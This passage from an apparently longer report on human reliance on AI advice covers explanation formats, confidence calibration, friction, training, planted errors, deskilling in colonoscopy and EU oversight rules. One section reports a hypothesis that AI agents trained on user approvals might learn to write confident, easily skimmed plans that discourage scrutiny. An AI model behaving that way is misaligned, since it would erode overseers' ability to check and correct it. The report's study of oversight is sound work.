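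The trial therefore varied both the order in which clinicians saw things and the independence of the second opinion. Those who answered first got a less independent one, which may be why they did less well on the final decisions. A hospital can avoid this by having the system analyse each case before it receives the clinician's answer, and hiding the result until she has answered. Her first answer would also give the hospital the data it needs to measure reliance. On present evidence, this data is a better reason to ask for a first answer than any large gain in accuracy.

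### With what explanation

Designers often add explanations, hoping operators will use them to spot the machine's mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested three kinds: a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, and a written explanation from a language model. Another group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

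| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The written explanation seems to have had much the same effect as telling people to trust the AI more. It persuaded people even when dermatologists had rated it poor. The explanations rarely contained made-up symptoms, but they often included vague signs, such as an irregular border, that were only partly visible in the image.

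A persuasive explanation can still improve accuracy overall if the machine is right often enough. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people kept responding in the same way, the explanation would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 58 per cent of cases. The AI was right in 83 per cent of cases here, so the explanation helped overall. The value of that gain depends on which errors the explanation prevents. Across all the displays, AI help mostly spared people needless worry. It raised accuracy by about 11 points on harmless moles, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas.

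The physicians showed a different pattern. On their own, they named the right disease first 11.5 per cent of the time, and the AI raised this by an average of 21.5 points. They gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7), but that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that explanations harm doctors. Physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with the written explanation than without any AI.

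Wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu told Zewe that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one. Medical students did the same task and were more likely than the physicians to defer to the AI, which supports this account. But the physicians started with only 11.5 per cent of their answers right, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. It might lower it more on diseases they usually recognise.

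Radiologists seemed to benefit from a longer explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions, either without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without AI. It was 5.0 points higher with a diagnosis and little or no explanation, and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but these two gains could be due to chance.

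However, the format changed the model's answers as well as their presentation. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65 per cent when it listed five diagnoses and only the first was counted. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases that could reveal a difference.

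The reasoning did not clearly help radiologists reject mistakes either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, about 30 per cent of their answers matched it if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent if they saw only the diagnosis. With the list of five, 63 to 80 per cent matched its wrong first choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of anything missing from it. These percentages are uncertain because GPT-4 gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and not always on the same cases. They are still a reason to test whether a list of alternatives keeps doctors open to other diagnoses before assuming that it will.

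Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, yet their confidence rose. They knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, and would have done much better by always following it. Steyvers et al. found that longer explanations from language models raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge which answers were right. An organisation that wants explanations should therefore keep them short and have them express doubt when the model's confidence is low.

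### With what confidence

A machine's confidence is *calibrated* if the machine is right 80 per cent of the time when it states 80 per cent confidence, and likewise for every other level. Suppose such a machine is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and an operator working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, however confident the machine is.

| Confidence shown | Cases | Machine right | Operator right | Better to follow |
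|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 280 | Machine |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 210 | Machine |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 210 | Operator |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 830 right in total |

The operator does best by following the machine when its confidence is above 70 per cent and relying on her own judgement when it is below. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this level the switch-point, where the machine and the operator are equally accurate.

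As with an operator's trust, calibration alone is not enough. A machine that showed 80 per cent on every case would also be calibrated, but the operator could not pick out the 300 cases on which her own judgement is better. She would get 800 right by always following it, instead of 830.

Miscalibration, on the other hand, can be easy to correct. Suppose the machine showed 99, 95 and 90 per cent where the table has 95, 80 and 60. An operator who believed these figures would follow it every time and get 800 right. Engineers could check its past cases, find that it was right in only 60 per cent of those marked "90 per cent", and correct the display. A similar correction would not help if the machine showed the same confidence on every case. A buyer should therefore ask how much more often the machine is right when its confidence is high than when it is low, as well as whether the percentages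 are accurate.

The confidence that language models state in words or numbers is often too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 per cent but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, although their answers were reasonably accurate.

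Overconfidence can be extreme on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its stated chances averaged 62 per cent, but it succeeded on about 10 per cent. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower is better, and stating 10 per cent for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. The selection makes the model look worse than it would on a random set of problems, because the problems whose difficulty it underestimated were the most likely to be chosen. But people also tend to use a machine on tasks it seems confident about, so the same effect may occur at work.

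Both companies have since released newer models. The large differences between models and tasks matter more than any one figure. Because of these differences, an organisation has to compare stated confidence with accuracy on its own cases, and do so again after each upgrade.

Advice may help operators much less when the confidence shown with it is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice came with high, medium or low confidence. When right advice had high confidence or wrong advice had low confidence, seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points when the confidence was reversed. The researchers' measure of automation bias was also about three times as high in these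 misleading cases.

Fregosi and colleagues call their two conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the conditions are closer to a perfectly informative signal and a perfectly misleading one. When a calibrated machine reports 90 per cent confidence, it is still wrong one time in ten. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without a confidence level. It shows that people respond strongly to stated confidence, whether that helps or harms their decisions, but not how much an ordinary, imperfect confidence display would help.

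Other evidence suggests that the benefit is modest. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which showing confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the AI. It also describes a study in which people decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than it was. This could be because people often give good advice too little weight. Exaggerating confidence is risky, though, because it also makes the machine's mistakes more persuasive, and operators who discover the exaggeration may stop believing the display.

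*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports a new experiment that first calibrated the model and then adjusted the displayed figures using prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh gains and losses. This improved people's decisions. A simpler option for many workplaces is to replace the percentage with the action it supports. In the example above, the display could show the machine's answer when its confidence is above 70 per cent and otherwise prompt the operator to decide alone.

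### With what friction

*Engaging with AI* (2025) describes a *cognitive forcing function* as a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive decision and makes the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They made people request the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

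Steps that reduce over-reliance can also lead people to refuse good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, half of the advice was wrong.

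Some participants saw plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, or with red and pink highlighting on the words the model was least certain of. Another group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when their first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns use these results to estimate the number of good decisions per 100 disagreements. A good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

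| Display | Followed right advice | Refused wrong advice | Good decisions if half the advice is right | Good decisions if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55 | 64 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64 | 70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57 | 53 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both helped people reject wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more right advice. This trade-off is reasonable when half of the advice is wrong. But if people behaved the same way with a machine that was right in 90 per cent of disagreements, both displays would do more harm than good. The drops in following right advice could be due to chance, so the last column is not a forecast, but it shows why tests should measure how often people reject right advice as well as wrong advice.

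Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, but this result is a weak basis for a general rule. The disclaimer had no such effect on the jar estimates, and Bo and colleagues made enough comparisons that one modest improvement could be due to chance. They also warn that people may stop noticing a message that appears under every answer. None of the displays significantly changed final accuracy on either task.

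Friction also takes time. People spent longer on the advice when it had highlighting, and longest when they had to work out the answer themselves. In the jar task, leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first estimate. It also reduced the share who moved at all towards good advice from 91 to 67 per cent, perhaps because some did not think the calculation was worth the effort.

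Another drawback of highlighting was that people may not know whether the colours show the model's uncertainty about a word or the chance that its answer is wrong, which are different things. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that how finely a display breaks down a model's uncertainty changes how people check the model's output. A 2026 paper on visual uncertainty cues by Ojewale and colleagues, cited in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, is titled *More is not better*. A designer who wants to mark doubtful parts of a report should therefore test whether readers check those parts or merely trust the whole report less.

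An organisation can limit how much friction slows operators down by reserving it for cases where it is likely to help. If operators record their own answer first, the system can ask for a reason only when they are about to replace that answer with a type of recommendation the machine often gets wrong. Most decisions would then be as quick as before. This would not catch cases where the operator and the machine give the same wrong answer, because the system would ask for a reason only when they disagree.

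### With what label

The same recommendation can have a different effect if operators believe it came from a person. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A randomly assigned label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The exercise had five answers, and a list showed which were correct. The fair mark was 8 for teachers whose list showed four correct answers and 2 for those whose list showed only one.

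When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had set it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the gap with the colleague label. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Silicon Canals reports those gaps as 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI.

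The teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the colleague's, but the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took severity as a sign of competence. But the teachers gave these ratings after entering their own marks, so, as Silicon Canals points out, those who had accepted a mark may have rated its source highly to justify their decision. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or considered themselves good with technology, but the study does not establish that these groups really differed from the rest.

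Removing the AI label would be a poor remedy because operators need to know where a recommendation came from to use what they know about that source's mistakes. The label was also a much smaller problem than the teachers' inaccuracy under either label. They missed the fair mark by well over a point, although they could have worked it out by counting ticks. Some were probably anchoring on the suggested 5. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so we cannot tell how many, but a school could find out by hiding the suggestion from half of its teachers until they had entered their own mark.

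The task took a few minutes, had an obvious answer and affected no real student. Teachers in a school might check more carefully when a child's grade depended on it, or less carefully at the end of a pile of forty scripts.

### Matching the display to the error

The best display depends on which error operators are making. These experiments assigned displays at random rather than according to errors the participants had already shown, so the matches between errors and displays below are reasonable starting points that an organisation still has to test.

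| Error observed | Display to try | Possible cost to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Operators reject right recommendations of most kinds | The machine's accuracy on this kind of case, next to the operators' own | More wrong recommendations accepted |
| They accept wrong recommendations of one kind | No recommendation for that kind of case | Good advice lost on those cases |
| They accept wrong recommendations of many kinds | Their own answer first, then a request for a reason if they switch | Time, and right recommendations rejected |
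| They decide cases they should refer to someone else | Automatic referral when the machine's confidence is low | Needless referrals |
| They become surer without becoming more accurate | A shorter explanation, or none | Less evidence for checking the answer |

The doctor who judged 400 X-rays in the earlier example shows why the match matters. She got 354 right with the machine's help, while the machine alone would have got 360. She gave up 8 of the 20 right answers that only she had. If friction from an extra step saved four of those answers but also made her reject six more of the machine's right ones, her total would fall to 352.

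Her other problem was that she sometimes followed the machine on blurred images, where it did badly. If the hospital hid the machine's answers on those images, she would get 14 of the 20 blurred cases in which they disagreed right. If she had been following the machine as readily on blurred images as on sharp ones, this would be only one or two more than before, and her total would be about 355. Most of her losses came from rejecting good advice on sharp images, where the machine was right in 54 of the 60 disagreements. Showing her that figure might persuade her to follow the machine more often. If it did not, the hospital could let the machine decide the sharp images and have her judge the blurred ones without seeing its answers, which would bring the total to 368.

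## Training operators and keeping reliance right over time

Operators keep learning from a machine's successes and failures, so even a good display does not determine how they will use the machine a year later. If it is right 99 times in 100, nearly all of their experience encourages them to trust it, and they may not notice the one time it is wrong.

### How trust and checking change with experience

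Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tracked this learning in 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis and, if the student agreed, carried out the repair. Students could first check the diagnosis against the system's readings, which they had to open one by one.

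Some students worked for two hours with a diagnostic aid that made no mistake until the end. Their trust rose over the first hour and a half, and then a single wrong diagnosis brought it slightly below its starting level. Others saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

A sharp loss of trust after one failure may be reasonable. Suppose an operator knows only that a machine is right either 99 or 90 per cent of the time. A failure is ten times as likely from the worse machine, while a success is only 1.1 times as likely from the better one. By Bayes' rule, it takes about 24 successes to offset one failure. But operators can also lose trust for a poor reason. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in 2006 that failures on tasks operators find easy undermine their trust, although those failures may be weak evidence of how the machine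 performs on hard tasks.

Students who had seen an early failure kept checking more thoroughly even after their trust had recovered. They opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. A survey of their trust would not have shown this lasting change. A longer run of correct diagnoses did less harm than Manzey and colleagues expected. Among students who had seen no failure, 6 of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20.

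### Complacency and workload

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely by attention. Complacency occurs when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for her attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who oversaw an automated monitor while doing two manual flight tasks caught 33 per cent of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant, but 82 per cent when it kept changing. People with no other task caught nearly all of the failures.

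Operators are partly right to pay less attention to a reliable machine. If a check takes one minute and the machine is wrong once in a thousand cases, staff spend nearly 17 hours checking for each error they could catch. That is worth the time if an error could kill a patient, but not if it would only misfile a letter. An organisation that wants every case checked therefore has to give operators time to do it, not just tell them to be vigilant. It can also return the task to them occasionally, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes as an established way to prevent complacency.

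Operators can also look at evidence without taking it in. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. In the experiment with 88 students, five people did the same, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. A log showing that a doctor opened a scan is therefore weak evidence that she examined it. Time spent on each reading may be a better clue, because students who caught the wrong diagnosis in the earlier experiment had spent longer than usual.

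### Training that includes machine failures

Letting trainees see a machine fail is more effective than telling them it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some people to occasional wrong diagnoses during training, and those people later checked the aid more thoroughly. About a fifth of all the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis after training. In the experiment with 88 students, 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

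Practice with one kind of failure may not prepare operators for others. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people trained with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who saw it miss some faults during training later caught more of the faults it missed than those who had only been told it could fail. But they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result is still a reason to train operators on each kind of failure that could do serious harm. The Patriot crew in Kuwait, for example, needed practice with false alarms that looked like missiles, and a drill in which the radar missed a missile might not have helped.

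Trainees should also learn the machine's real error rate and how to recognize its failures, because a course full of wrong recommendations can leave them too suspicious of it. Manzey and colleagues caution that changes that take months or years at work happened within hours in their experiments, so the results do not show how often operators need a refresher.

### Planted test cases

At work, a good machine makes too few errors to keep operators in practice at catching them or to show whether they would. Airport screeners have the same problem because they rarely see a real bomb. Airports' X-ray software can therefore insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag, then tell the screener whether she caught or missed it, a method called threat image projection. Rarity itself also makes people more likely to miss a target. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005),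 volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. If a reviewer misses one, her employer could give her a break, other work or more training. They have not tested this on people who oversee agents.

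Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations a month, of which ten are wrong. Her employer plants 20 more errors each month, and over three months she catches 48 of the 60 planted. Her detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 68 to 88. Without planted cases, the employer would have at most the 30 real errors from those months to measure her by, and might not know about most of them.

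The planted errors also raise the share of wrong recommendations from 1 to about 3 per cent, so the employer should check that reviewers do not start rejecting more correct ones. It should model the planted errors on mistakes the machine has made, because catching obvious errors does not show that reviewers would catch real ones. The system must withdraw each planted error before anyone acts on it, so that no patient receives a fictitious drug dose, for example.

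### Feedback on one's own reliance

Another remedy is to tell operators when they are trusting a machine too much or too little. A University of Western Australia experiment, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), tested this with people who managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Participants whose trust was inappropriate got a message advising them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make people better at judging when to accept the advice. A more transparent display improved that judgment, sped up their decisions and reduced their workload.

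This is probably because participants learned to be careful without learning which advice to doubt. More specific feedback might work better, though this experiment did not test it. For example, a hospital could tell a doctor that she accepted the machine's answer on 14 blurred images last month and that nine of those answers were wrong.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Pieces*, followed 51 drivers who find work through apps as they used an AI tool in their everyday work. The tool recommended work schedules and showed how uncertain its predictions were. The drivers' trust depended on both their first impression of its accuracy and their later experience. Showing uncertainty raised trust when it was presented in a way that fitted the drivers' decisions. This supports being honest about uncertainty from the first day, but higher trust does not necessarily mean better decisions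 about when to follow the tool.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost skill

Careful operators still need the skill to do better than the machine when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to remove that skill. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and people get both mainly by doing the work themselves. The machine is also likely to fail in unusual situations, which require more than ordinary skill from an operator who has had little practice.

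Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they hardly ever take over. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant may do it well only because they once ran it by hand, which their successors will not have done.

Manzey and colleagues saw a small version of this within hours. When students went back to working without the aid, most had become better at stabilising the system by hand, but those whose aid had carried out the repairs for them had not. Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer, perhaps because they had kept checking the aid's diagnoses. Staff are most at risk of losing skill in the parts of the job that the machine has taken over completely, and an organisation can use this to decide what they should practise.

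### Detection rates in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and those who find them in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers.

After introducing AI, the clinics switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before its introduction and three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out the examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145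 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried. Osmani also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting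 the bowel, which would have helped test whether they were rushing.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

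| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after AI than before it. But the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points. The measure also excludes small polyps, which could be the ones the Polish doctors detected less often. The AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it.

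Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results can be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively on a day without them, but recover the habit after the AI is permanently removed. That would be a problem for clinics where the AI is sometimes unavailable, but it would also mean that the harm need not be permanent.

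Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, compared more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study came from a single centre and that the system's developers were among the researchers. Doctors also tend to improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

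Clinics may still be right to keep using the AI even if the Polish fall is real. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before their clinic adopts AI, and afterwards in 36 per cent with it on and 22 per cent with it off. The clinic then finds adenomas in more patients overall than before if it uses AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. The trials may exaggerate the gain, though, because doctors in their comparison groups may have been using AI on other days, which could already have lowered their unaided detection.

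In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors who put less effort into spotting polyps may put more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a polyp. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. In a published reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. The proposed practice requires so few resources that it is worth starting before those trials produce results.

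### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them and repeatedly asks for approval, so she starts approving without reading. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses the knowledge she needs to judge it. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim and discourage scrutiny.

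One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of its plan as it unfolds. The difference is real, but their evidence that users lose skill comes largely from studies in other settings, including the disputed colonoscopy study, and from developers' own accounts. The last step, in which training rewards poor oversight, is possible, but they have not observed it.

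In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures do not show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

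### When an update makes good habits wrong

Operators can also come to rely on a machine wrongly because it has changed. Suppose a clerk assigns invoices to accounts with a machine's help. Over months she has correctly learned to follow it on typed invoices and to use her own judgement on handwritten ones. If the supplier then updates the model, that habit may no longer be right.

| Correct answers | 500 typed | 500 handwritten | All 1,000 |
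|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Old model alone | 490 | 300 | 790 |
| New model alone | 440 | 450 | 890 |
| Clerk with old model | 490 | 400 | 890 |
| Clerk with new model, same habits | 440 | 400 | 840 |

Suppose a clerk using a model's recommendations gets 890 of 1,000 invoices right, and her trust in the model is well calibrated. An update then raises the model's accuracy from 79 to 89 per cent, but she now gets only 840 right. Even if she learns to follow the new model on every invoice, she will only return to 890.

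*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls an update *compatible* to the extent that the new model still gets right what the old one got right. The study found that an incompatible update can worsen the combined results of people and AI even when the new model is more accurate. Here, the new model fails on at least 50 typed invoices that the old one handled correctly, and the clerk has stopped checking them.

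A small test would have revealed the problem. On 100 typed invoices, the old model would make about two errors and the new one about 12. The supplier's overall accuracy figure would have shown only an improvement. The company should run the test before the update goes live, then tell the clerk which kinds of invoice are now safer to leave to the machine and which are riskier.

### A monitoring routine

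Each time the machine makes a recommendation, an organisation should record it, along with the model's version and settings, the kind of case, the operator's final decision and how long the operator took. It should also record the operator's first judgement, if given, and the right answer, if it later becomes known. The organisation also needs to rerun the machine on a fixed set of past cases with known answers, which the supplier must not see.

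Staff can judge a random sample of cases without the machine, as suggested earlier for detecting faults. Doing so also gives them the unaided practice they need, by Bainbridge's argument, and shows whether their own accuracy is falling.

| What to watch | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|
| The machine and its inputs | Any new version, setting, scanner or data source, or a new mix of cases |
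| Accuracy on the fixed set | A clear fall for any kind of case, even if the average rises |
| Disagreements in the unaided sample | A marked change from the usual number |
| Planted errors | Operators catch fewer than before |
| Right recommendations | Operators reject more than before |
| Review time | It falls while approvals stay the same, or does not rise for harder cases |
| Accuracy without the machine | It falls from one quarter to the next |

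The limits should allow for chance variation. If the doctor and the machine normally disagree on 22 of the 100 cases in a weekly sample, chance alone will produce more than 30 disagreements about once a year and more than 34 about once every ten years. A hospital might therefore take another sample if the count exceeds 30 and investigate immediately if it exceeds 34.

When reliance changes, the machine's error rate is the first thing to check. Suppose reviewers used to overrule the machine in 8 per cent of cases and now do so in 4 per cent. If it makes half as many errors on the fixed set as before, the reviewers may have adjusted correctly. If its error rate has not changed, planted cases can show whether reviewers still catch as many errors. If they do, they have probably stopped rejecting correct recommendations, which is an improvement. If they catch fewer, they have come to rely on the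 machine too much.

The remedy depends on what the checks show. If reviewers miss errors mainly at the end of long sessions, they need shorter sessions or a change of task. If they miss one kind of error, they need training with examples of it. If the machine has become worse on one kind of case, the organisation can return to the previous version or withhold recommendations for those cases until it has retested the machine on them. If people are rejecting good advice after a much-discussed failure, they need to know what caused the failure, whether engineers have fixed the problem, and how the machine has since performed on similar cases.

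Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to meet the measure. A reviewer whose manager wants at least a minute per case can leave the window open for a minute. An organisation will get more accurate figures if it reports most of them by team, keeps them out of pay and promotion decisions, and tells staff that it plants test cases, but not when. After any remedy, it should retest with new planted cases, because reviewers may remember the old ones.

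## Writing the balance into rules and requirements

Once an organisation has decided how operators should use a machine, it has to put this in writing so that suppliers know what to build, staff know what to do and inspectors know what to check. Laws and official guidance are the obvious models. Most require a capable person to oversee the machine but set no limit on how often that person may accept its mistakes or reject its good advice.

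| Text | Who must act | What a tester could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers design for oversight, and users assign people to do it | Whether a person can override and stop the system | Whether that person rejects its mistakes |
| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | The military services design, test and train, and senior officials approve some weapons | Whether the tests, training and approvals took place | How much human judgement is "appropriate" |
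| European aviation classes (proposed) | Developers show that an AI system suits its class | How the design divides the work | How often a crew should follow the system |
| US guidance on clinical software | Software companies show the basis for recommendations | Whether a doctor can see that basis | Whether she uses it |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Organisations that use a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight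 (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

Awareness of automation bias is much harder to test than a stop button, which an inspector can press. A supplier might try to satisfy Article 14's awareness clause with a paragraph in the manual, and an operator who has read it may still accept wrong recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. Article 14 also leaves out under-reliance, so a nurse who ignored every alarm would not breach the awareness clause.

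The Act has a firmer rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check from records that both confirmations took place, but two people who study the same poor image may make the same mistake. EU or national law can lift the rule for police, border and asylum work.

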